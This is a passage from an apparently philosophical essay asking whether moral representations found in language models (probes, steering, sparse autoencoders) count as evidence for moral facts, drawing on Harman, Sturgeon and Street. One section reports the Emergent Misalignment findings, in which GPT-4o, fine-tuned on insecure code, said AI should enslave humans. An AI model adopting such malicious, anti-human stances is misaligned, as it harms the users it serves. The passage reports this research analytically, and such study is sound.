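Llama-2 is clearly better, but much of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in each place's country would score about 0.96. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every representation he tried, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

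Word associations contain a surprising amount of geographic information. For example, the names of places farther east have vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe cannot show that a model has an internal map, not that models lack one. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also recovered positions, though only approximate ones, from vectors for place names, using a different model.

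The argument about moral facts does not depend on whether the model has a map or only a mass of associations. Either way, its information came from text, and the positions of the cities explain what people wrote. People write that Lyon is south of Paris because it is, and a traveller who thought otherwise would soon discover the mistake.

Text can also describe the layout of places that do not exist. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that they could estimate where places are in Middle-earth from patterns in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A probe might recover that layout from a model too. To find out whether a recovered layout matches anything real, we have to look at what the writers were responding to, which in Tolkien's case was maps he had invented.

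We therefore can't conclude that moral facts explain nothing because training explains a model's moral judgements, or that moral facts are real because the model has learned an orderly pattern. We have to return to the link between moral facts and human judgement. If cruelty leads people to condemn an act, the exclusion problem arises there just as it did before language models existed.

### Street's evolutionary argument

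Sharon Street's 2006 article "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" challenges that link. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For instance, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors with these tendencies would generally have left more descendants than those without them.

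Creatures with a different history would probably value different things. Charles Darwin suggested that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Street argues against realists who think that evaluative truths hold independently of everyone's attitudes. These realists have to say whether natural selection pushed human judgements towards those truths. If it did not, it would be a remarkable coincidence for most of the judgements to be true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

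If selection did push people towards the truth, the realist has to explain why knowing moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street thinks it is simpler to say that their moral judgements helped by leading them to respond to their circumstances in useful ways. True beliefs about leopards helped people survive because there were leopards that could eat them. But a parent who felt bound to feed his children would have had more surviving children whether or not he really had a duty to.

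Harman's argument is easy to confuse with Street's. Harman asked whether we need moral facts to explain moral judgements, whereas Street asks whether those judgements are likely to be true, given their origin. Schechter separates challenges like Harman's from the question of how people could be reliable about morality, where being reliable means at least doing "significantly better than chance would predict".

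Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing is valuable. If she is right, a corpus of human writing records some of the attitudes that make moral claims true, and a model trained on it may be well placed to learn those attitudes. The record is rough, though, especially if moral truth depends on what people would think after learning more and reflecting carefully.

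Michael Huemer, who believes in mind-independent moral truths, objects that natural selection is too slow to explain recent changes in moral opinion, such as the enormous change in attitudes to slavery and the position of women within a few generations. He thinks the best explanation is that people have come to know more of the moral truth. But culture can change quickly, and people pick up false beliefs from those around them as easily as true ones. So the speed of the change counts against a purely biological explanation, but it doesn't show that moral truth explains the change.

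### A naturalist reply

David Copp, a naturalist, replied to Street in 2008. On his theory, roughly, a moral claim is true if it corresponds to a rule in the moral code that would best serve a society's needs, which include peace and cooperation among its members. Since groups and individuals often did better when people cooperated, evolution could have led people towards moral beliefs that were at least approximately true, even though it never selected them for being true.

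Street answered that Copp has to assume a substantive moral view to reach this conclusion. He does, but that does not obviously defeat his argument. We also rely on what people have seen when we argue that human eyesight is reliable. Copp can say that he no more needs an entirely neutral starting point than a biologist who studies vision does.

The two cases still differ, because almost everyone who disputes the reliability of eyesight agrees on what it would take for there to be a leopard in the tree, while people who dispute the reliability of moral judgement often disagree about whether serving a society's needs has anything to do with being right. Copp's facts about needs can explain why cooperative attitudes spread, but we can't tell from the evolutionary explanation whether those facts are the moral facts.

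Selection may also have favoured suspicion of outsiders, and a society can meet some of its needs by robbing its neighbours. Naturalists will want to say that people who thought such robbery was permissible were mistaken. To say this, they need a theory that gives the neighbours' needs some weight, and a reason for choosing that theory that doesn't repeat the moral judgement under dispute.

If something like Copp's view is correct, the corpus contains many partly successful attempts to describe how people can live together, and a model can learn from them much as it learns geography. If moral facts are mind-independent and Street is right that nothing led people towards them, the moral writing in the corpus is more like Tolkien's text. It is orderly enough for a model to learn from, but it is no guide to anything outside the writers' minds.

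### Does training add anything to testimony?

Suppose human moral judgements have some connection with moral facts. A model that has learned from those judgements is then like someone repeating what others have said. If Anna tells us that a bridge is unsafe, and Ben repeats it because Anna told him, Ben gives us no additional evidence about the bridge.

But training does more than repeat people's judgements. It combines the views of a huge number of people and lets a model apply the patterns in their judgements to cases that none of them considered. It may also make some of their views more consistent. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that searches without human supervision for labels that are mutually consistent and predictable according to a model. Across three benchmark datasets and four models, the method labelled moral judgements better than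 the pretrained and chatbot baselines.

This suggests that models contain a good deal of moral information before developers train them to answer as assistants. But this information is about human judgement, since the models had already learned from human writing and people decided which benchmark answers count as correct. A model trained on the writings of people who shared a mistaken morality could be just as consistent.

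In some fields, training can take a system beyond its human sources. Lu discusses AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go at first with the help of human games and, in later versions, by playing against itself. Professional players began to study moves it had discovered. Self-play could produce new discoveries because the rules of Go determine who has won, so every game supplied new evidence about which moves work. Similarly, developers can train language models on programming and mathematics problems whose answers software can check.

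Nothing plays that role for moral answers, where a high score reflects only someone's preferences or written principles. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) asks whether AI could nevertheless find something in its training data that goes beyond human constructions. It might, for example, notice that the reasons people give for condemning cruelty to dogs apply equally to pigs. That would be a real discovery about what people's views imply, but the conclusion would still depend on those views being true.

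### The 101 writers

The benefit of combining many views depends on how accurate they are. Suppose 101 people each write down whether a particular act is wrong. They judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. A model learns from what they write and then gives whichever answer was more common. Its answer will be right if at least 51 of the writers are:

Pr(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), for *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

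Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* writers out of 101. This is an instance of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Each writer is right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be, but the majority is right about 98% of the time. In this case, we can learn much more from a model trained on their testimony than from any one writer.

If each writer instead has a 40% chance of being right, the same formula gives the majority only about a 2% chance. Combining their views is then far less reliable than asking a single writer.

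The model cannot tell these situations apart using only the text. In both, about 61 writers typically give one answer and about 40 give the other. Across many such acts, a model that matched these proportions would have an average loss of about 0.67 on the answer word in either situation. If it always gave the more common answer, it would seem equally confident in both, and a probe could separate the acts it labels wrong from the rest just as cleanly in one as in the other. A sharp pattern shows that the writers' judgements have some structure, but not that the judgements are true.

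We can check whether writers are reliable about cities by going to look. For moral judgements, Sturgeon instead assumes that people began with views close enough to the truth for reflection to improve them. In this example, that means assuming the writers are right more than half the time, which no amount of text from the same writers can establish.

### What shared bias does

The calculation also assumed that the writers make their mistakes independently. People who grow up in the same society, read the same books or belong to the same species do not. Suppose each writer is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of moral questions, but a shared prejudice lowers this to 30% on the other quarter. Each writer is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is almost always right about the first group and almost always wrong about the second, so it is right about 75% of the time instead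 of 98%.

Adding more writers would not help if they share the prejudice. Among a million independent writers, each right 60% of the time, the majority would almost certainly be right, but among a million who share the prejudice, it would still be wrong on a quarter of the questions. Nothing in the corpus would distinguish those questions from the rest, because the writers would split about 70 to 30 on every question.

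Street argues that if mind-independent values exist and selection had no connection with them, people would agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. She does not claim that evolution made people systematically prefer falsehood, so a more extreme case fits her worry better than the writers who are right 40% of the time. In this case, on half of the questions 90% of writers are right, and on the other half only 10% are.

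| Writers | Typical split | Majority right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 61 to 40 | 98% | 0.67 |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 61 to 40 | 2% | 0.67 |
| Shared prejudice on a quarter of questions | 71 to 30 | 75% | 0.61 |
| Agreement unrelated to the truth | 91 to 10 | 50% | 0.33 |

The last group gives the model the clearest pattern and the lowest loss, although its majority is right no more often than a coin flip. This is because the training objective rewards predictability, and a shared bias makes people's judgements more predictable.

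Copying also reduces the number of independent views. If the 101 texts are roughly equal numbers of copies of five originals, and each original author had a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 68% of the time. Developers remove many duplicate documents from a corpus, but they cannot easily remove an opinion that thousands of people have reworded from the same sermon or newspaper.

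A real model can do more than reproduce the majority view in its training data. It can learn how different kinds of writers differ, and continue a religious pamphlet in one way and a socialist one in another. Later training affects which of these outlooks it expresses when a user asks for its own view. A comparatively small group of people may have most of the influence at that stage, and they often follow the same written instructions.

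In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) consider a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that we might read this as a sign of "a socially real system of moral meaning" instead of immediately treating it as a moral error. This seems right as a description of what the model has learned. We may learn from this pattern that some people put loyalty to friends above honesty towards strangers, but not whether they should.

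A developer who assumes that moral facts exist and that the model detects them may be especially likely to overlook this. Lu reports Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank's warning that, without a reliable way of knowing moral facts, an AI designed on realist assumptions could mistake bias for moral fact.

Agreement between people and models is weak evidence for the same reason. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *could we find evidence for moral realism*, suggests that if very different minds arrived at the same moral intuitions, this would be some evidence that a moral truth exists. It also raises the objection that agreement between humans and AI could come from shared human data. With present models, almost all of it probably does. Even models from rival companies, which may differ in design, are trained on many of the same websites.

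## What moral representations have been found in models, and what explains their shape?

Models trained on the same websites can agree in their moral judgments without having learned what is wrong, so some researchers have studied the internal patterns behind the answers. Harman's side can explain a moral representation as a record of what people call wrong. Sturgeon's side can say that acts as different as a beating and a fraud share a moral property, and that people write about them similarly partly because they respond to that property. Both sides can accept that a model has moral representations, so the details matter more, such as which acts a representation groups together and what else activates it.

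### A moral direction in BERT

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) reported the first moral direction in a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The transformer was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained mainly on books and English Wikipedia.

Researchers put verbs such as "help" and "steal" into questions like "Should I steal?" and recorded the numbers BERT produced for each question. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They had picked verbs ranging from clearly good to clearly bad, and the leading direction ran from the good verbs to the bad ones, accounting for about 26% of the variation. With randomly chosen verbs, the leading direction accounted for about 15%, and its correlation with people's judgements was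 moderate at best.

A phrase's position along the direction is its moral score, which runs from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. Schramowski and colleagues compared the scores with people's yes-or-no answers to the same questions. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online, where 1 would be a perfect match.

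Some of the errors were large. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, although nearly everyone approved of it. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, although the students were evenly divided and most of the online group approved. A vegetarian who thinks BERT had learned something about meat that the online group had missed would also have to explain the low score for helping old people. When BERT had to fill in what kind of behaviour eating meat is, its top choices included "dangerous", "healthy" and "prohibited". Those words belong as much to writing about diet and religious rules as to writing about ethics, which fits Harman's explanation.

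Sturgeon's side can point out that the direction responds to more than bad words. The researchers also tested it on 966 pairs of sentences, each with one describing something acceptable and one describing something wrong. In one pair, someone shoots at a paper target in the first sentence and at a person the same distance away in the second. The direction picked out the acceptable sentence in 84% of the pairs, so it must respond to something about the case as a whole. But that could be the danger to the person, which is a natural fact, or the fact that people condemn shooting at people. The result therefore doesn't favour either side, and the researchers say that such models offer no view on what is actually right or wrong.

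They also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. On prompts that tend to lead to toxic language, the strictest filter lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 29%. The direction is therefore useful for filtering, but a filter applied from outside cannot show that either model relies on the direction when producing text.

### Six moral concerns and their overlap

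A single direction cannot show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from cheating. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the six concerns in Moral Foundations Theory. The three models, all from the research institute Ai2, were two versions of OLMo-2, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token. None had yet been trained to answer like an assistant.

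Each concern had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote them from hand-written examples. The probes were trained on 32 pairs and correctly classified nearly all the sentences in the other 8. With only 16 test sentences, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The probes did almost as well at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, so they can probably classify many of the sentences from vocabulary alone.

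The more interesting results are about the angles between the six directions. For two directions *u* and *v*, each scaled to length one, the overlap is:

*u* · *v* = cos θ

The overlap between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If all six directions pointed the same way, the model would detect moral subject matter without distinguishing its kinds. If all six were at right angles to one another, nothing in the model would connect the six concerns.

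In the middle layers of the smaller OLMo-2, the average overlap was about 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. If each direction were made up of a part shared by all six and a part of its own, the shared part would account for about 26% of each direction's squared length.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the overlap among the moral probes with the overlap among six probes for non-moral properties: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The non-moral probes, built with the same method and number of sentence pairs, had an average overlap of 0.013. This rose to 0.53 when six non-moral probes all used a single pool of neutral sentences, which shows that a poor choice of comparison sentences can create overlap by itself. The moral probes avoided this problem because each moral sentence had its own neutral partner.

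The difference between 0.26 and 0.013 is less impressive than it looks, because care, fairness and loyalty are all moral concerns, while tense, number and topic are largely unrelated. Probes for six kinds of weather might well share a component too, because all the sentences would be about weather. Reblitz-Richardson mentions that a control for emotion is also missing. Moral sentences are often emotional, so the shared component might represent emotion. Testing this would require several sets of emotional but non-moral sentences, each paired with neutral ones.

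Sturgeon's side could say the shared part represents what cruelty, cheating and betrayal have in common, while Harman's side could say it reflects the language of blame that people use for all of them. But these probes separate moral text from neutral text rather than wrong acts from right ones, so they could group a sentence praising a rescuer with one condemning a torturer. The shared part may indicate only that a text is about morality, which both sides can easily explain.

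### Other sentences and moral dilemmas

If the direction for care represents care in general, different sentences about care should give roughly the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on the larger OLMo-2 with 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated, five for each concern. The six directions from these scenarios again overlapped with one another, but each overlapped with the original direction for the same concern by only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same calculation, the original directions for *different* concerns overlapped by about 0.41 on average at a nearby layer.

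Directions calculated from five scenarios are noisy, which lowers their overlap. Even so, these figures suggest that each direction depends heavily on the particular sentences used to calculate it. This weakens the case that the directions represent a moral property shared by different kinds of acts.

The directions did better on a set of 300 dilemmas. The relevant directions scored the dilemma higher than a neutral sentence in more than 90% of comparisons. However, Claude wrote both the dilemmas and the original sentences, so the two sets may share habits of phrasing that human writers would not have.

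Each dilemma sets two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, because following the rules would mean hours more pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for the 15 possible pairs of concerns. About 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two concerns, compared with about 4% for planes formed by unrelated concerns.

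On the paper's interpretation, the model represents the tension between the two concerns rather than a verdict on the case. The 12% is evidence that the model represents both concerns, but the other 88% may not represent tension. It could instead reflect that the dilemmas are brief stories, while most of the original sentences are plain statements. A researcher could test this by comparing the dilemmas with equally eventful stories in which no concerns conflict. A clear representation of tension would still be compatible with both sides of the debate, since people often write about being torn between duties.

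### How early the pattern appears

Ai2 had saved 37 copies of the smaller OLMo-2 during the early part of its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow how the overlap developed.

| Training step | Average overlap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The overlap was close to its peak by step 2,000, when the probes still had about ten percentage points of accuracy to gain. It then declined slowly as the directions for the six concerns became more distinct. The paper concludes that the arrangement of moral concepts forms before the model finishes learning to tell moral from neutral text.

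The gap is fairly short, though, because accuracy had almost levelled off by step 5,000. Some of the early rise in overlap may also come from the probes. A probe that mostly fits noise will point in a nearly random direction, so overlaps should increase as the probes start to fit real signal.

On Harman's account, the pattern could form early because words of praise and blame are common, and learning how people use them improves the model's predictions quickly. On Sturgeon's account, the model might first learn what different wrongs share and then learn to tell them apart. To choose between these explanations, we would at least need the same kind of curve for other subjects, so we could tell whether morality is unusual or whether a model learns any common subject this way.

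### The missing groups

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that its six moral concerns form two clusters. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. If a model's representation had the same structure, concerns in the same cluster would overlap more than concerns in different clusters.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted division with every other way of splitting six concerns into two sets of three. There are only ten such splits, so even if the predicted one fitted best, the *p*-value would be 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the smaller OLMo-2, the *p*-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted split ranked no higher than fourth at any layer. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that there is no evidence for the grouping, but warns that the test cannot rule out a small effect.

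Instead, the most consistent pattern was a pairing of care with sanctity, which fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. The paper suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable. But at the three layers for which it reports every overlap, care is closer to fairness or loyalty than to sanctity. The pairing may be partly a product of the clustering method, which has to assign every concern to a cluster.

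This result is not a serious problem for either side. Psychologists based the two groups largely on surveys, in which people who care a lot about loyalty also tend to care about authority and sanctity. A corpus mixes the writing of all these people, so even a faithful record of their opinions might not preserve the groups. Sturgeon's argument doesn't depend on Moral Foundations Theory.

### What was the corpus claim tested against?

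According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the arrangement of the directions "reflects corpus statistics", but the study did not measure any corpus statistics. The claim is an inference from two findings. The directions did not form the groups that psychologists predicted, and their arrangement was similar in three models of different sizes and designs.

The three models learned from comparable text, so the study never varied the factor that is supposed to explain their similar arrangements. The models also shared a training objective, and the study used the same sentences to build their probes. Any of these shared factors could have made the arrangements similar. The author acknowledges that models trained on substantially different text might give different results.

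In a weak sense, the training text almost certainly explains how the moral directions are arranged, because they barely overlapped before training and the models had no other source of moral content. But this would have been equally true if the predicted groups had appeared. A stronger claim would be that a particular feature of the text explains, for example, why loyalty is closer to authority than to care.

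Ai2 publishes its training data, so someone could test that by counting how often words about loyalty appear near words about authority, doing the same for every other pair of concerns, and checking whether the counts predict the overlaps. A more demanding test would be to change how often these concerns appear together in the data, train a new model, and check whether the overlaps change as predicted.

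If both tests succeeded, Harman's side would have a detailed account of how the model acquired its representation from the text. But Sturgeon's side would still ask why people write about loyalty and authority together, just as one can ask why people write that Lyon is south of Paris.

### Fourteen more models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers a wider range of developers. Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues studied seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair had a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used five concerns, leaving out liberty, with about 200 scenarios for each. The psychologists had written some of the scenarios, and a language model wrote the rest.

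They computed each direction as the difference between the model's average activity on moral scenarios and its average activity on breaches of mere convention. Using breaches of convention as the comparison should make the directions less likely to represent rule-breaking in general. They also measured the sentences' emotional tone with a program that scores individual words, and the moral scenarios were not consistently more negative than the others. This partly addresses the worry about emotion, although such a program may not score a sentence like "You see a teen laughing loudly as a person fumbles with their groceries" as negative.

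Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In every base model, posts about a concern tended to score higher on its direction than the comparison posts. The researchers conclude that the moral structure comes from learning to predict text, and that later training only modifies it. Later training made care much easier to separate in one Llama model, but made all five concerns harder to separate in one Qwen model.

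The separation on real posts was modest, although the paper calls the directions "highly separable". The median base model scored a labelled post higher than a comparison post about 56% of the time for loyalty and about 61% for authority, where guessing would give 50%. Even these figures come from the layer that worked best for each model and concern. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, the comparison posts scored higher at about a third of the layers.

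These models did not show the two predicted groups either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, but sanctity was far from the other concerns in 12 of them. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Loyalty was also close to authority in the OLMo models, but sanctity was less clearly isolated. The two studies used different sentences and distance measures, so we cannot tell whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods.

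Yu and colleagues think their results support pluralism about human morality over the theory that all moral judgement is about harm. A defender of the harm theory can easily reply that a model can distinguish assault from betrayal because they are different subjects, even if people condemn both for the harm they do. Someone who thinks both acts share the property of wrongness can reply the same way. So the acts may have something in common even if the model represents them along separate directions, and overlapping directions would not show that wrongness is what the acts have in common.

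### Suffering without wrongdoing

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look at the patterns in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In this study, GPT-5.1 wrote the first descriptions of the features, and human experts corrected about 8% of them.

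In one Llama model, the feature that GPT-5.1 most confidently linked to care responds to graphic descriptions of suffering and atrocity. One text that strongly activated it describes maggots eating rabbits alive. The rabbits die horribly, but the maggots have done nothing wrong. If this example is typical, the feature represents suffering, and the model would need something else to distinguish suffering caused by a crime from suffering caused by a disease.

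Other labels have even less to do with morality. A feature classified under authority responds to mentions of assistants, including assistant professors, and one classified under fairness responds to the quality of medical evidence. The researchers treat the labels only as a guide and rely mainly on steering for evidence that these features affect the model's moral answers.

The care feature raises the exclusion problem from the debate about people. Suffering often makes an act wrong, so a feature for suffering helps predict where people write "wrong". Harman's side can explain the feature without mentioning wrongness. A naturalist on Sturgeon's side can reply that wrongness consists partly in causing suffering, but then the feature represents only one part of wrongness. This is one of the few results that slightly favour Harman, since the property shared by the texts that activate the feature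 seems to be non-moral.

### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues also steered the models both ways along each moral direction, at one layer and at strengths of up to 20% of the activity's normal size. They then had the models rate statements from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's moral concerns. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings rose and fell roughly linearly with steering strength. Steering had little effect on the models' general knowledge, and the 11 models they checked lost at most 2.25 percentage points on a standard test.

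The steering clearly changed the answers, but the researchers tried every layer and, among those with a good linear fit, kept the one with the steepest response. We would want to know how often the same search succeeds with random directions before judging how remarkable 68 out of 70 is. Reblitz-Richardson also found that steering affected the text a model produced, but describes those results as preliminary because they lacked such a control.

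The researchers also steered the models away from authority and towards care, to see whether other attitudes changed as psychologists would expect. Answers about six other values, such as kindness and tradition, moved in the expected direction in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. The steering was also expected to make the models describe themselves as more liberal, but only 4 of the 14 did, and another 4 did not change noticeably. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's main text that steering recovered the known link between moral concerns and political views.

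Even perfect control over a model's moral answers would not settle the dispute between Harman and Sturgeon, which is about whether the moral features of acts explain what people wrote about them in the text used to train the model.

### Insecure code and villains

A very different experiment seems more promising for Sturgeon. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. None of the examples mentioned morality. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original model almost never did.

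A control used the same flawed code, but the users in the examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the broad misconduct, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The misconduct also depended on examples in which the assistant gave the code to someone who had not asked for flaws and might be harmed by them.

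Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later looked for the internal change behind this effect. They trained models on other narrow material, such as bad medical advice, and calculated the difference between the models' internal activity during harmful answers and during harmless ones. Removing the direction given by this difference reduced misconduct even in models that had learned to misbehave from different material. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o and found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model misbehave. The ordinary text that activated it most included quotations from morally dubious characters.

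Sturgeon's side can say that flawed code, dangerous medical advice and praise for tyranny have almost nothing in common except that they are bad. If the model moves from one to the others through a single direction, that direction seems to represent what unites them. Explaining what Hitler did by his depravity is similar, because a single trait accounts for very different acts.

Harman's side can answer that the training corpus contains many villains, and that writers who describe someone sabotaging a customer's computer usually make that person nasty in other ways too. After training on sabotage, a model may continue the text as if such a character were speaking. The OpenAI finding about quotations supports this explanation.

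The experiments show that the model generalises over something broader than computer code, but not that this is badness. A willingness to harm the person one is talking to could also unite the cases, and we can describe that willingness without calling it bad. A realist may ask why fictional villains have the combinations of traits they do. If real people with one vice tend to have others, writers may have learned the pattern from life. But psychologists would have to establish that tendency by studying people, since a model trained on the stories would behave the same way if the writers had merely copied one another.

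### Judgements that change with the context

If a model's moral answers depend on wrongness, they should change when morally relevant facts change and stay the same otherwise. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

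They varied the dilemmas in three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another added vivid details of suffering, such as terrified screams, and another replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. They repeated each dilemma 60 times with different wordings of the question and different orders of the answers, and measured:

shift = Pr(break the rule | varied dilemma) − Pr(break the rule | original dilemma)

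Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that usually followed the rules shifted about as much as those that did not. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most, by about 12 points, when the dilemma involved someone close to them, and least, by about 8 points, when it spelled out the benefits. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to the benefits.

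Models that gave similar verdicts to people's did not necessarily respond as people did when a dilemma was changed. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas. OpenHermes, a smaller model, agreed on only 35%, but its responses to added benefits and suffering were closer to people's than GPT-4o-Mini's were.

Whether a shift counts against a model depends on one's moral views. Many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers, so changing the answer for a relative may be correct. A shift caused by vivid details is harder to defend, since the researchers intended those details to leave the outcome unchanged. If adding a few screams changes the answer, the wording seems to explain the change better than wrongness does. Sturgeon's side could reply that the screams give the model evidence of worse suffering than it would otherwise have inferred.

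Every variation also added a reason to break the rule, so some of the shift might come from a general tendency to go along with whatever a prompt emphasises. The results would be easier to interpret if some versions had added reasons to keep the rule and others had added irrelevant details of the same length.

Other studies suggest that models do have such a tendency. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Gabriel Simmons that models tailor their moral justifications to the political identity in the prompt. They also cite research showing that models endorge general principles but then judge particular cases differently. Sauter and Schirmer mention experiments in which rephrasing a question changed the model's moral judgement.

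One explanation for such findings is the "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis, that models learn from training to sound like thoughtful moral reasoners without learning to reason like them. This would be an extreme version of Harman's picture, in which even the models' record of what people call wrong is shallow. The hypothesis fits the results about political identity, but it less easily explains BERT's ability to tell a paper target from a person, which requires some sensitivity to what is happening in a case.

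Steering cannot rule out the ventriloquism hypothesis, because a direction that makes a model give more weight to care on a questionnaire might only make it talk more like a caring person. A better test would keep the speaker's manner and politics fixed and change only how much harm an act does. If the model's verdicts changed with the amount of harm, the hypothesis would explain them poorly, although Harman could still say that the model had learned which harms people condemn.

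## What findings about a model would count as evidence for moral facts?

A model whose verdicts follow the amount of harm in a case may have learned which harms people condemn. It may also have learned to pick out harm itself, or wrongness. To choose between these explanations, we need to know where their predictions differ. There are at least four hypotheses about what a model's representation of "wrong" tracks, meaning what it varies with from case to case:

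- The usage hypothesis is that it tracks what writers call wrong.
- The features hypothesis is that it tracks natural features of acts, such as harm and deception.
- The informed-response hypothesis is that it tracks what people would disapprove of under certain conditions, such as knowing how an act affects everyone involved and having had time to think.
- The moral-property hypothesis is that it tracks wrongness itself, a moral property that natural features realise.

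All four possibilities are consistent with the model having learned everything from text. It could learn to track harm, or wrongness, through text, just as models learn the latitudes of cities. Harman's side would be content to find that the model tracks usage or features. Someone who believes in mind-dependent moral facts would look for evidence that it tracks informed response, and Sturgeon's side would hope to find that it tracks the moral property.

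### Four tests

The simplest test uses new cases. Suppose a landlord offers a "sleep credit", which lowers the rent for tenants who let a bedroom speaker play advertisements while they sleep. If nobody has written about sleep credits, a model has no verdicts on them to copy. If it tracks usage, its answer should depend on the wording and on which familiar cases the description resembles, so renaming the scheme a "sleep tax" might change its answer. If it tracks harm and deception, its answer should depend on how badly the tenants sleep and whether they knew what they were agreeing to.

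Most published evaluations are poorly suited to this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which may be in newer models' training data. Almost all the papers also presented cases with the morally relevant details already picked out. A harder version of the landlord test would mention the speaker on page nine of an ordinary lease, so that the model had to pick out the detail itself.

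Another test is to swap the labels "right" and "wrong" on some of the training examples. Swapping them on all the examples would tell us little, because the classifier could divide the acts into the same two groups and exchange the groups' names. If it had given "wrong" a probability of 0.9 for some act, it could give "right" that probability after the swap, and its loss would be no higher.

A partial swap is more informative. Suppose a researcher labels every lie "right" but leaves the labels for theft, assault and all other acts unchanged. If the model tracks usage, it should learn to label lies "right", but if it tracks deception, it should still represent lies as similar to frauds and forgeries, and sometimes still label an unfamiliar lie "wrong".

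A test for such slips would need a control, because exceptions to any regular pattern are hard to learn. The researcher could teach another model that whales are not mammals and compare how many examples each model needs to learn its exception. She would also have to start with a model that had not been trained on text in which millions of people condemn lies. The insecure-code experiment came close to this design, but its examples showed bad conduct without any moral labels that could be reversed.

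We could more directly separate wrongness from what writers call wrong by training a model on writing by people who approved of a grave wrong, such as slavery. We could also train two models on corpora that share no authors or sources, and see whether the models agree.

| Hypothesis | New case | Lies labelled "right" | Authors who approved of slavery | Separate corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Answer follows the wording and familiar cases | Model learns that lying is fine | Slavery falls among permissible acts | Models agree only where their writers do |
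| Features | Answer follows harm and deception, whatever the wording | Lies stay close to frauds, and the model sometimes slips back | Slavery falls among severe harms, if the text describes the suffering | Models agree where both corpora describe the same features |
| Informed response | Answer matches what people think once they know the effects | Model slips back if informed people would condemn lying | Slavery falls among wrongs, if its defenders would have condemned it once informed | Models agree where both groups would agree once informed |
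| Moral property | Same as features | Same as features | Same as features | Same as features |

These predictions are about the model's internal representation, which may differ from its output. A model could represent slavery as a severe harm and still praise it when completing a planter's pamphlet, because praise is the likely continuation.

### Why two of the hypotheses make the same predictions

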